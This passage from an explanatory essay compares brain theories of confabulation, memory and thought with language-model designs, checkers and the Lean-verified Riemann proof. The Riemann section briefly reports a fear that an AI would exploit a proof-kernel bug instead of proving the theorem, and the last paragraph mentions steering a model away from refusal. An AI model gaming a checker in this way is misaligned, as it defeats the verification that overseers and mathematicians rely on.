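The equation follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it is not evidence about brains. The empirical assumption is that the product of the four ratios in brackets is about the same for every plausible conclusion. If so, the product of pairs ranks the conclusions in the same order as cogency does. Hecht-Nielsen thought the assumption likely to hold for the last word of "the train was going south", conceded that it is not guaranteed in general, and supposed that evolution had made it hold in brains.

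Hecht-Nielsen tested the method on phrases, using 10,000 common words and about 5.25 million links learned from 1.4 billion words of text. It completed "driving west on interstate" with "highway" or "freeway", and "beaches are covered with" with "pools". It returned nothing for dozens of nonsense phrases, such as "tune card fly bold", but also nothing for "the facts point to", which has many good completions. In the theory, a module whose symbols all receive too little input reaches no conclusion, which he equates with "I don't know". By the same rule, a system with no links between Edda Varnholt's name and any date should give no birthday. A system that only generates can therefore sometimes abstain without testing whether its answers are true.

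These experiments tested an algorithm rather than a brain, and the theory remains a research programme. In January 2006, UCSD Jacobs School of Engineering's *ECE Adjunct Professor Opens Neuroscience Lab in Calit2* announced a laboratory that would work out predictions for experimental neuroscientists to test. The following year, the book's description called the theory "probably not yet scientifically testable".

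### Naming what is in front of you

The computer scientist Volker Tresp and co-authors have developed a theory in which seeing and remembering both mean decoding a shared brain state into symbols. In *The Tensor Brain* (Tresp, Sharifzadeh and colleagues, 2020), the symbols form short statements with a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "Jack knows Mary". Details of the theory have since changed, but it still has two main layers. The representation layer holds the brain's current state, which many parts of the brain can read and change. The index layer contains a symbol for each concept the person has, such as "dog" or a particular dog, Sparky.

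Tresp and Li (2024), in *How the (Tensor-) Brain uses Embeddings and Embodiment to Encode Senses*, describe how the layers interact. Each symbol k has a vector a(k), the strengths of its connections to the representation layer. If γ is the activity of that layer and b(k) a constant for each symbol, the probability of symbol k is

P(k) = exp(b(k) + a(k)·γ) / Σ exp(b(j) + a(j)·γ)

where the sum runs over competing symbols, such as all colours or all kinds of animal. This has the same form as the formula a language model uses to choose a token. The brain then draws one symbol and adds its vector to the input of the representation layer, q:

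q ← q + a(k)

The next symbol depends on this new state, much as a language model's next token depends on the token it has just added to the text.

Suppose someone sees a dark animal that is equally likely to be a dog or a puma. If the brain first draws "Sparky", a dog the person knows, and this raises the score for "dog" by 3 relative to "puma", the probability of "dog" rises from 50% to 95%. The brain can then add what it remembers about Sparky, such as that he is friendly and belongs to Jack. If the animal is really a puma, these additions will be wrong too. Henry's answers went wrong in a similar way when he invented an adoption to explain his children. The theory also allows the brain to avoid committing to one symbol by adding a mixture of all the symbols' vectors, weighted by their probabilities.

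To remember an event, the brain reactivates a vector it stored at the time and decodes the resulting state with the same two layers. People therefore use the same decoder to report what they see and what they remember, but the states it decodes have different origins.

In a longer paper, also called *The Tensor Brain*, Tresp, Sharifzadeh and colleagues (2021) tested a computer version on labelled photographs. They measured how often it gave objects the right labels, such as their class, colour and age.

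| Average accuracy of labels | No feedback from symbols | Feedback from the single most active symbol | Feedback from a weighted mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects the system had not met before | 78.0% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| Objects it had met in training | 89.6% | 95.9% | 95.1% |

Feedback made little difference for new objects, and committing to one symbol made the labels slightly worse. Feedback helped a good deal with familiar objects, especially in judging whether something was young or old, where accuracy rose from 76.5% to 94.6%. So decoding in several steps improved accuracy mainly when the system had stored information about the particular object.

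The system also recovered 81.6% of relations between kinds of objects that had not appeared together in that relation in training, against 76.1% and 78.8% for two earlier methods. These are good results for a program that describes pictures, but the researchers did not compare it with brain recordings. They do cite neurons in the human medial temporal lobe that respond to very different pictures of the same person, and sometimes to the person's written name. Such cells could be part of an index layer, though neuroscientists still disagree about how localised the brain's concepts are. Tresp and Li describe the theory as "primarily a computational model".

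The 2020 paper calls producing one statement after another "chatterbox decoding". The shared brain state makes the statements more likely to agree but does not guarantee it. Tresp and colleagues suggest that a later stage of processing could deal with contradictions.

### Rebuilding a memory

The evidence that people reconstruct their memories is much stronger than the evidence for either of these theories. In 1995 the psychologists Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott read people lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream". In their first experiment, people wrongly recalled the obvious missing word, in this case "sleep", 40% of the time. Memory and imagination also seem to rely on some of the same parts of the brain. In 2007 Demis Hassabis and co-authors tested patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is needed to form new memories of events, and found that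 most had difficulty imagining new scenes, such as lying on a tropical beach.

Eleanor Spens and Neil Burgess proposed a mechanism in 2024. In their model, the hippocampus records an event after a single exposure and later replays it, for example during sleep. The replays train a second network in the neocortex, which learns to compress events into short codes and rebuild them. Once this network can predict most of an event, the hippocampus needs to keep only the unusual parts. Roughly,

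remembered event = g(z) + d

where z is the compact code, g(z) is what the network generates from it, and d is the stored detail that the network would have got wrong. As d fades, the memory drifts towards a typical event of its kind.

Spens and Burgess simulated this with networks that learned from images. When the networks rebuilt images of handwritten digits, the results looked more typical than the originals. The model also reproduced people's tendency to remember a close-up photograph as showing more of the scene than it did. Its ability to explain a range of known findings with one mechanism supports the model, but other models might explain them too. Researchers have not shown that the brain trains itself in just this way.

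The model suggests how remembering could differ from confabulating if both are generated. Suppose someone remembers a cake at a friend's birthday party. The cake may be part of the code or the stored detail, in which case the memory depends on there having been a cake. Or the network may have supplied it because most birthday parties have one, in which case the person would have remembered a cake even if there hadn't been one. The belief then fails Nozick's conditional about falsity. It is also a confabulation by Bernecker's definition, since it doesn't depend in the right way on an earlier experience. The same network produces both memories, and they may feel the same and both be true.

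In his 2024 paper *Self-Improvising Memory*, the biologist Michael Levin describes a memory as a compressed message from a past self, which the present self has to interpret without access to the original experience. Compression discards details and context, so several interpretations may be possible. Levin considers this an advantage because a body and its surroundings change, and a memory that preserved the past exactly might be of little use.

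Levin's main example is a caterpillar that turns into a moth or butterfly. Much of its brain breaks down and reforms, and its new body moves and feeds differently. In 2008 Douglas Blackiston, Elena Silva Casey and Martha Weiss trained caterpillars to avoid a smell by pairing it with electric shocks. Those trained late in the caterpillar stage still avoided the smell as adult moths. In 2013 Tal Shomrat and Levin found that trained flatworms whose heads had been cut off kept some trace of their training after growing new ones, though it showed only after a short reminder.

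Both experiments show that memories can survive drastic changes to a nervous system. They give less support to the idea that animals creatively reinterpret their memories, since the moths avoided the same smell for the same reason as before. Levin's account is a research programme for interpreting such results, and he extends it far beyond brains, to cells and evolving lineages. He also values memories for being useful, but a useful memory can be false, so a reinterpreted memory would still have to depend on what happened to count as knowledge.

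### Each thought from the ones before

The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz has argued since 2025 that human language is autoregressive, meaning that people produce each word from the words before it, as a language model does. He thinks thought and memory probably work this way too. On his view, when someone is asked about their childhood, the question starts a sequence in which each part of the answer prompts the next. The brain stores the ability to continue the sequence rather than a record to retrieve. His main argument is that language models can produce fluent and sensible language from patterns in language alone. If those patterns are enough, he sees little reason to suppose that people use another method.

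That argument shows at most that the method could work, not that people use it. There is more direct evidence that people predict words. In 2022 Ariel Goldstein and co-authors reported recordings from electrodes in the brains of nine epilepsy patients who were listening to a 30-minute podcast. Before a word began, the patients' brain activity carried information about which word was coming. The internal states of language models also predict brain activity during listening and reading fairly well. But Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth found that models trained on other tasks, such as translation, predict brain activity about as well as models trained to predict the next word. The match may therefore show only that brains and language models both pick up generally useful features of language. It also concerns understanding other people's words, while Barenholtz's claim is mostly about producing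 one's own.

Slips of the tongue are compatible with his view, because a system can produce one word at a time while its internal state already contains words that come much later. Someone who says "a lack of pies" for "a pack of lies" must have had "lies" ready before saying "lack". Language models can plan ahead too. Anthropic's 2025 circuit study found that before starting the second line of a rhyming couplet, Claude already represented words that could end it.

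The claim is also hard to test because many processes unlike language models are autoregressive in a broad sense. For example, a planet's next position can be computed from its last two. To make a specific claim about thought, Barenholtz has to say what each step depends on. If each step depends only on earlier words and thoughts, nothing would correct a train of thought that drifted from the facts. If it also depends on what the person sees and on traces of past events, those traces could make some of what the person says knowledge. The available data don't settle which is closer to the truth, so this too is still a research programme.

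### Predicting a cup and predicting a sentence

Predictive processing, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark have done much to develop, also treats the brain as a generator. Higher levels of the brain predict what lower levels will register. The lower levels send back the error, the difference between the prediction and the signal, and the higher levels revise their predictions to reduce it. In the simplest case, the new estimate is

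m = μ + K(x − μ), with K = σₚ²/(σₚ² + σₛ²)

where μ is the prediction, x is what the senses report, and σₚ² and σₛ² measure the uncertainty of each.

Suppose you expect a cup to be 10 cm from the edge of a table, with an uncertainty of 4, and you see it at 16 cm. In good light, with a sensory uncertainty of 1, K is 0.8 and your estimate is 14.8 cm. In dim light, with a sensory uncertainty of 16, K is 0.2 and your estimate is 11.2 cm. In complete darkness you have only the expectation, so you would reach for the cup at 10 cm.

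Hecht-Nielsen's rule would instead give 16 cm in either light, because that position makes the visual report most likely and cogency ignores how probable a position was beforehand. In 2004 Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert tested people on a similar problem. Volunteers pointed at a target without seeing their hand, while a cursor showed the hand's position shifted sideways by 1 cm on average. The blurrier the view of the cursor, the more they relied on the average shift. This is good evidence against the claim that all cognition maximises cogency, even if people neglect prior probabilities when they judge engineers and lawyers.

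Other experiments show that people can perceive things that aren't there when expectations weigh too much. In 2017 Albert Powers, Christoph Mathys and Philip Corlett repeatedly paired a visual pattern with a faint tone, until people sometimes heard the tone when only the pattern appeared. People who regularly heard voices, whether or not they had a psychotic illness, were more likely to do this. Results like these support parts of predictive processing, but it is much less certain that the whole brain works by reducing prediction error. Critics say the broadest versions of the theory could fit almost any result.

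Some proponents call ordinary perception a "controlled hallucination", where the control comes from the senses. A language model in pretraining lacks this control. It also learns from its prediction errors, but it predicts what people wrote, so predicting a common myth reduces the error. If you expect to see a cup where there is none, the error remains however many people share your expectation.

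The other difference is that a chatbot without tools receives no error signal as it writes. It continues from "March 12" whether or not the date is correct. A person reaching for a cup gets new information throughout the movement, and most of it doesn't depend on what they expected. They can also move their head or turn on a light to get more.

Someone who answers a question about their past has no such help. Henry senses nothing that conflicts with his claim that he has been married for four months, and a dreamer senses hardly anything that could correct the dream. In these cases people are closer to a chatbot without tools, and how much they know depends on what earlier contact with the world has left in the code.

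### Thinking without language

The main objection to comparing people with language models is that human thought doesn't seem to need language. In a 2005 study, Rosemary Varley and co-authors tested three men with severe damage to the language areas of the brain. The men had great difficulty with grammar, including using word order to tell, for example, who hit whom. They could still do arithmetic in which order matters, such as subtraction, division and problems with brackets. Other patients who have lost nearly all their language can solve logic problems, find their way around and work out what someone else is thinking.

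Brain imaging supports the same conclusion. Evelina Fedorenko and co-authors identified a network of brain areas that responds strongly when people read or listen to sentences, but little or not at all when they do arithmetic, hold things in memory or listen to music. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson concluded that language is mainly for communication and that thought doesn't depend on it. Both kinds of evidence are strong evidence that producing sentences and reasoning are different activities in the adult brain. But adults may have learned to reason partly through language before they could do it without, and these findings don't rule out that talking to oneself helps with some problems.

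The objection is most serious for a version of Barenholtz's view on which thinking consists of producing words. It also counts against one part of confabulation theory, since Hecht-Nielsen describes the language modules as the hub of human cognition, and damage to a hub should disrupt far more than language. The objection is weaker against the Tensor Brain, because its inner statements are supposed to be older than speech and might survive the loss of it. Generative memory and predictive processing don't depend on words. So thought could still be decoding even though it is separate from language, but most of what it decodes would then not be language.

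Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and co-authors applied the distinction to language models in 2024. They separated formal linguistic competence, which is command of a language's rules and patterns, from functional linguistic competence, which is the ability to use language to do things in the world and draws on reasoning, factual knowledge, and an understanding of the situation and other people. They judged that models had largely mastered formal competence but were uneven at functional competence, and that improving the latter would often take more than predicting text. Consistent with this, models have since become very good at mathematics after developers trained them on problems with checked answers. The sentence "Edda Varnholt was born on March 12" fully meets the formal standard whether or not the date is right.

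Confabulating patients often show a similar split. Henry speaks in well-formed sentences and his explanation of the adoption makes sense, so he can still construct answers. In *Brain Fiction*, Hirstein argues that the brain's ability to construct a plausible answer is separate from its ability to check one, and he attributes confabulation to a failure of checking.

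## What these theories imply for how the systems should be built

If confabulation is a failure of checking, as Hirstein argues, a language model needs a checker. Other theories of thinking suggest different repairs, and one suggests that none is needed. Engineers have built at least a rough version of each design, so we can compare what the theories predict with what the systems do.

### Training and scale alone

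On Barenholtz's view, people think by continuing a sequence, so a language model already has the right structure and lacks only training and size. *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) describes the boldest form of this idea, the scaling hypothesis. The hypothesis is that people express so much of their thinking in language that a network able to predict language well enough would have to build an internal model of all of cognition.

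A chess experiment gives this view some support. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-14B on 12,002 chess positions with written explanations of the best move. The model learned the format perfectly, but in 100 test positions only 38 of its moves were legal, and it made 28 false claims of checkmate. Kshirsagar then trained it further with an automatic reward. An illegal move or a false claim of checkmate scored −1, and a legal move scored higher the closer it came to a chess engine's best move. After this training, 52 moves were legal and the model made no false claims of checkmate, although it had no access to a checker during play.

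None of the test positions was a real checkmate, so the model may have learned never to announce one. It also found the best move only about one time in ten, no more often than before. A program that applies the rules of chess supplied every reward, so the result doesn't show that predicting text would have been enough. For a fact missing from the texts, such as Edda Varnholt's birthday, more training could only teach a model to respond that it has no date.

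Even if thinking is only decoding, a model may need to decode some notes before it answers. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception*, explain why. A network of fixed depth can do only so much computation per token, and some text is too intricate for it to predict directly. Let x be the visible text and z a hidden sequence, such as notes. Then

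p(x) = Σ p(x, z)

where the sum runs over all possible notes, and the joint distribution p(x, z) can be much simpler to model than p(x). In a detective novel, for example, a remark in the last chapter may depend on clues from hundreds of pages earlier. For a reader who keeps a list of suspects up to date, it depends mostly on the list. Chatbots that write out their reasoning already use notes of this kind. Yang and colleagues propose letting models take notes anywhere in a text and keep them, and eventually letting them invent their own format for notes, which need not be words.

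### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

In Qwen3-14B, a token is one choice out of roughly 150,000, so it carries at most about 17 bits of information. The internal state behind it is made up of 5,120 numbers, which can hold thousands of times as much. If language merely expresses a richer state, as in Tresp's Tensor Brain, a model that turns every step of its reasoning into a word loses the information that the word doesn't carry.

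In 2024 Shibo Hao and co-authors proposed Coconut, a method that avoids this. For a fixed number of steps, the model feeds its final internal state back in as the next input, instead of the vector for a chosen token, and then returns to producing words. In principle, one such state could represent several possible next steps at once. But *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) points out that the training doesn't directly specify what these states should contain.

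*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares what models could compute by reasoning in writing and by reasoning in vectors. To add 1,024 numbers in pairs, written reasoning records one sum at a time, which takes 1,023 steps. A wide enough network that reasons in vectors could do all 512 sums of the first round together, then 256, and finish in 10 rounds. Written reasoning has a different advantage, because sampling makes it random. A model can use random trials to estimate how many solutions a problem has when an exact count would take too long, and deterministic reasoning in vectors can't always match this. These results concern what networks could compute, which may differ from what they learn to compute.

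*Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (Borazjanizadeh and McClelland, 2025) describes Thought Gestalt, a model that works with both words and vectors. It generates one sentence at a time, then compresses that sentence into a single vector and adds it to a memory of the last 40. While generating the next sentence, it has access to these vectors but not to the earlier words. The model is still trained only on the penalty for mispredicted tokens, but the penalty on a later sentence also adjusts the weights that produced the earlier vectors.

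The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses among. After 50 million tokens of training, Thought Gestalt reached 23.2, compared with 24.0 for a matched version of GPT-2. They estimate that GPT-2 would need 5% to 8% more text to catch up. Using whole sentences seems to matter, since compressing arbitrary blocks of 25 tokens gave a perplexity of 24.7.

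They also gave the models the sentence "The son of Michael is John" and asked them to complete "The father of John is". With the least training, Thought Gestalt made the wrong name, John, about twelve times as probable as Michael. With the most, John was still about three times as probable. GPT-2 improved more slowly, but Mistral 7B, an ordinary language model trained on far more text, seems to have overcome the problem. Mistral's result fits the scaling hypothesis at least as well as it fits the idea of a richer state. The design also matches the theory only in part, because each vector summarises a sentence the model has already written, which makes it more like a memory than a thought not yet put into words.

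In a chess study, Kshirsagar tested whether such vectors affect what the model does. In another version of the model, four vectors replaced the first two sections of the written explanation. After reward training, this version made legal moves 61% of the time, more often than the version that reasoned in words. Kshirsagar then reran the test with different contents in the four positions.

| Content of the four positions | Legal moves before reward training | Legal moves after reward training |
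|---|---|---|
| The model's own vectors | 48% | 58% |
| One average vector, the same for every board | 48% | 58% |
| Random noise of the same size | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44% | 57% |
| Padding | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

The model played as well with a vector that held no information about the board as it did with its own vector. Replacing the vector with zeros ruined its play, but training had never included such an input, so this doesn't show that the model lost information it needed. Kshirsagar concludes that training with the vectors had improved the network's weights and that the model wasn't using the vectors as a scratchpad.

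This is one experiment on a weak chess player. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) notes that a model that still performs without its vectors may have switched to another method, so removing them can't show that the model is unable to use them. It also cites a study in which researchers could steer a model through its early vectors. A better test would use problems that the network can't solve in a single pass. Until then, the evidence that models reason better in vectors is weak. The method also has a drawback, since nobody can read the vectors to look for mistakes.

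### Translating language into a model of the world

If language and thought are as separate as the cases of Varley's patients suggest, a system should use language to take in a question and do its reasoning in a separate component. Wong and colleagues propose that a language model translate each sentence into a probabilistic program, which uses random choices to describe how a situation might have come about.

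Their first example is a tug-of-war tournament. The program gives each player a strength, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and a level of laziness between 0 and 1. A user then writes that Josh beat Lio, that he beat Alex, and that the two of them together could not beat him. Codex, a language model trained on code, turns each sentence into a condition. The program invents tournaments at random, throws away those that break a condition and keeps 1,000 that fit. To answer whether a newcomer, Gabe, would beat Josh, it computes

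P(Gabe wins | the story) ≈ kept tournaments in which Gabe wins / all kept tournaments

which comes to 23.9%. If the user adds that Gabe did beat Josh, the program's estimate of Gabe's strength depends on how lazy Josh is. A win over someone who rarely slacks off is better evidence of strength. The same method would make ignorance visible. A program told nothing about Edda Varnholt's birthday would return 365 equally likely dates, and a reader could see that it had no answer.

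Wong and colleagues present their examples as illustrations. They wrote the tournament model by hand, though they also show how a language model could write new ones. The translation is the weak point, because if Codex gets a sentence wrong, the program reasons correctly from false premises. Codex also has to decide how often someone with "a propensity to slack off" is lazy, which itself seems to require thinking. So the proposal doesn't separate language from thought as cleanly as the theory does.

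The computer scientist Yann LeCun also wants a separate world model, but one that a network learns, largely from video. In a 2022 paper he argued that it shouldn't try to predict every detail of what comes next. In a film of a car on a tree-lined road, the car's path is fairly predictable and the movement of each leaf is not. LeCun's design therefore predicts a representation of the next scene and minimises

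‖E(y) − P(E(x), a)‖²

where x is the present scene, y the next one and a an action. The encoder E turns a scene into a vector, and P predicts the next vector. E can leave out the leaves. Training also has to stop E from giving every scene the same vector, which would reduce the error to zero and teach the network nothing.

In 2025 LeCun's colleagues at Meta trained such a network, V-JEPA 2, on over a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories it had not seen. This is good evidence that the method works for handling objects, but little evidence about how it would handle facts like birthdays, which nobody can predict from anything else. A system designed to ignore unpredictable details would need to store such facts separately.

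### What fails in confabulating patients

Clinicians disagree about which check fails in confabulating patients. The neurologist Armin Schnider described a 58-year-old woman who wanted to leave hospital to feed her baby, though her child was over 30. Her memory was real but came from an earlier time. Schnider proposed that the orbitofrontal cortex, at the base of the frontal lobes, normally acts as a reality filter that screens out memories that don't concern the present before the person becomes aware of them.

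In Schnider's test, patients look at a series of pictures and point out any that repeat. Later they see the same pictures in a new series and have to point out only the repeats within that series. Patients who act on their confabulations increasingly pick pictures they remember from the earlier series. A chatbot that names Kazakhstan's capital as "Nur-Sultan" makes a similar mistake, since that answer was once correct. A reality filter for a chatbot would attach dates to facts and compare those dates with today's. It would not catch an invented birthday, which was never true.

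Asaf Gilboa and Morris Moscovitch's theory of strategic retrieval covers more kinds of error than Schnider's. Some memories come to mind directly, but others require a search, and the person then has to check the result. The check starts with a quick feeling of rightness, followed by a slower comparison with what else the person knows. In confabulating patients this checking fails. In 1997 Moscovitch and Brenda Melo found that such patients confabulated about historical events as well as their own lives, which is hard to explain as a confusion between past and present. But Schnider's theory is mainly about patients who act on their false memories, so the two theories may partly describe different disorders.

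The features for familiar names inside Claude resemble a feeling of rightness, and can misfire in the same way. A model could carry out the slower comparison by reviewing its own answer. But healthy people also compare a memory only with what else is in their own minds, and they still sincerely remember false details, such as a cake at a party that didn't have one. The clinical theories give engineers a reason to add a monitor, but little reason to think that one inside the system will be enough.

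### How independent the checker is

Suppose a generator is wrong in a share e of its answers. A checker fails to notice a share m of those errors, and accepts a share a of the right answers. Among the answers it accepts, the share that are wrong is

em / (em + (1 − e)a)

If the generator gets 20% of answers wrong, and the checker accepts 95% of correct answers and misses one error in ten, about 2.6% of accepted answers are wrong. If the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the generator and misses eight errors in ten, the figure is 17.4%, only slightly below the 20% with no checker. So a checker's general accuracy matters less than whether it catches the errors this generator makes.

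A model is the least independent checker of its own answers. In 2023 Jie Huang and co-authors asked GPT-4 to review its solutions to school mathematics problems without telling it which were wrong, and its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5%. Models trained to reason at length have since become much better at catching mistakes in arithmetic or logic, where checking is easier than solving. But self-review will not reveal a misprint that appeared in all of a model's training texts.

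A system that stores a model's beliefs can also require them to be consistent. In BeliefBank, which Nora Kassner and co-authors described in 2021, a language model's answers go into a memory, each weighted by the model's confidence in it. A separate program then looks for the set of true and false labels that overturns the least total weight of beliefs and rules. Suppose the memory contains "Canberra is Australia's capital" at 0.97, "Sydney is Australia's capital" at 0.60, and a firm rule that Australia has only one capital. The program rejects the claim about Sydney because it has less weight. In tests on facts about animals and plants, the method made answers more consistent and more accurate. The rules came from outside the model, so the memory was partly independent of it. The system would still accept an invented birthday, since it usually contradicts nothing else in the memory.

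Retrieved documents are more independent if their authors didn't copy one another or publish a chatbot's answers. A register of births could settle Edda Varnholt's birthday. But a model can still misread the document. In the HalluHard tests, web search nearly eliminated wrong sources but left many claims that the sources didn't support.

A proof checker depends least on the generator's judgment. In Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how confident they were. But *a* is close to zero for proofs as mathematicians normally write them, because those proofs leave out steps that Lean requires.

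### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Dozens of people had compiled the proof, two tools had confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted it.

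The checks on the statement are necessary because a kernel tests only whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem means what its readers think. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and Lean would reject any proof of it. But Lean would accept a valid proof of a true statement that someone had mislabelled. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code in October, the code didn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. Wong's design has the same weakness, because the translation can be wrong even when the reasoning is correct.

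Kernels can also have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding them this year, and that some people feared an AI would exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner hasn't seen an AI agent try this unless someone asked it to. He still wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false theorem. It was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that further checks of all 175,187 files found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, Claude, and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which six kernels also accepted.

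An unreliable generator can still produce knowledge if a reliable process selects which output to keep. While searching for the proof, Claude presumably wrote many steps that didn't follow, in the same form as those that did. Even if it was guessing every time, the resulting proof would not be a guess, because a false step could not have survived the checking.

It is harder to say who has the knowledge. A Claude model trained before November can't recall the proof in a new conversation unless someone supplies the files. Lean's kernel checks proofs much as a calculator adds numbers, and few people would say it believes the theorem. If anything knew the result before people did, the best candidate is the model, files and checkers together.

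The mathematicians who rely on the checks are easier to judge. Their belief is true and comes from a highly reliable process. It is also safe, because they could have been wrong only if several independent checkers had missed the same gap. So by most of the definitions that fit the Canberra example, they know that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

Most of them don't know why it is true. Alpöge published no explanatory paper. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying of the code, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it depends on thirteen hypotheses it doesn't prove.

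De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians value proofs because they can understand them, share them and check them without trusting anyone. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the Lean checks, so nobody has to take Alpöge's word for the theorem. But they do have to trust the software, and they don't learn any of the proof's ideas by running it. Before AI wrote such proofs, Johan Commelin's team had already verified a difficult theorem of Peter Scholze's without fully understanding the proof, according to a presentation by Lean (2026). Scholze had written that proof and could explain it, however, whereas people are still working out an explanation of the Riemann proof.

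### Where no program can check the answer

Few subjects have a checker like Lean. Programmers can test code and sometimes prove that it meets a specification, but someone has to write the right specification. Experiments check claims in chemistry or medicine, but they often take months or years. No program can decide why a war began, what a vague statute requires or whether a patient should accept a risky operation. In these subjects the checkers are mostly people, such as reviewers, judges and editors, who may share a writer's mistakes. A model can imitate their criticism, but then the check is no longer independent.

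Current chatbots already combine several of the designs. They write notes before answering, search for documents, and write and run programs. Writing and running programs is a looser form of Wong's proposal. Developers also train chatbots with automatic checkers. Reasoning in vectors and LeCun's predictor are still mostly research projects. Because successful systems mix these methods, their success doesn't favour any one theory. To compare the theories, researchers would have to vary one part of a system at a time.

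One experiment would train a model against checkers in mathematics and programming, then count how often it makes up claims about history. If these fell about as much as its errors in mathematics, training alone could produce a general habit of checking, as the first theory requires. If they hardly fell, that would favour an outside checker. To test reasoning in vectors, researchers could move the vectors from one hard problem into another and see whether the model then gives the first problem's answer. To test the separation of language from thought, they could give a world model the correct formal description directly. If most errors disappeared, they came from translating language into that description. The design would still have to beat an ordinary language model using the same amount of computation on unfamiliar problems.

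The monitoring theory predicts that a model with its monitor switched off will invent answers but keep its knowledge. Kazei's strongest push away from refusal had roughly this effect on Qwen3-1.7B, but the push mainly controlled how replies began. The prediction still needs testing in a model whose internal states distinguish facts from guesses.
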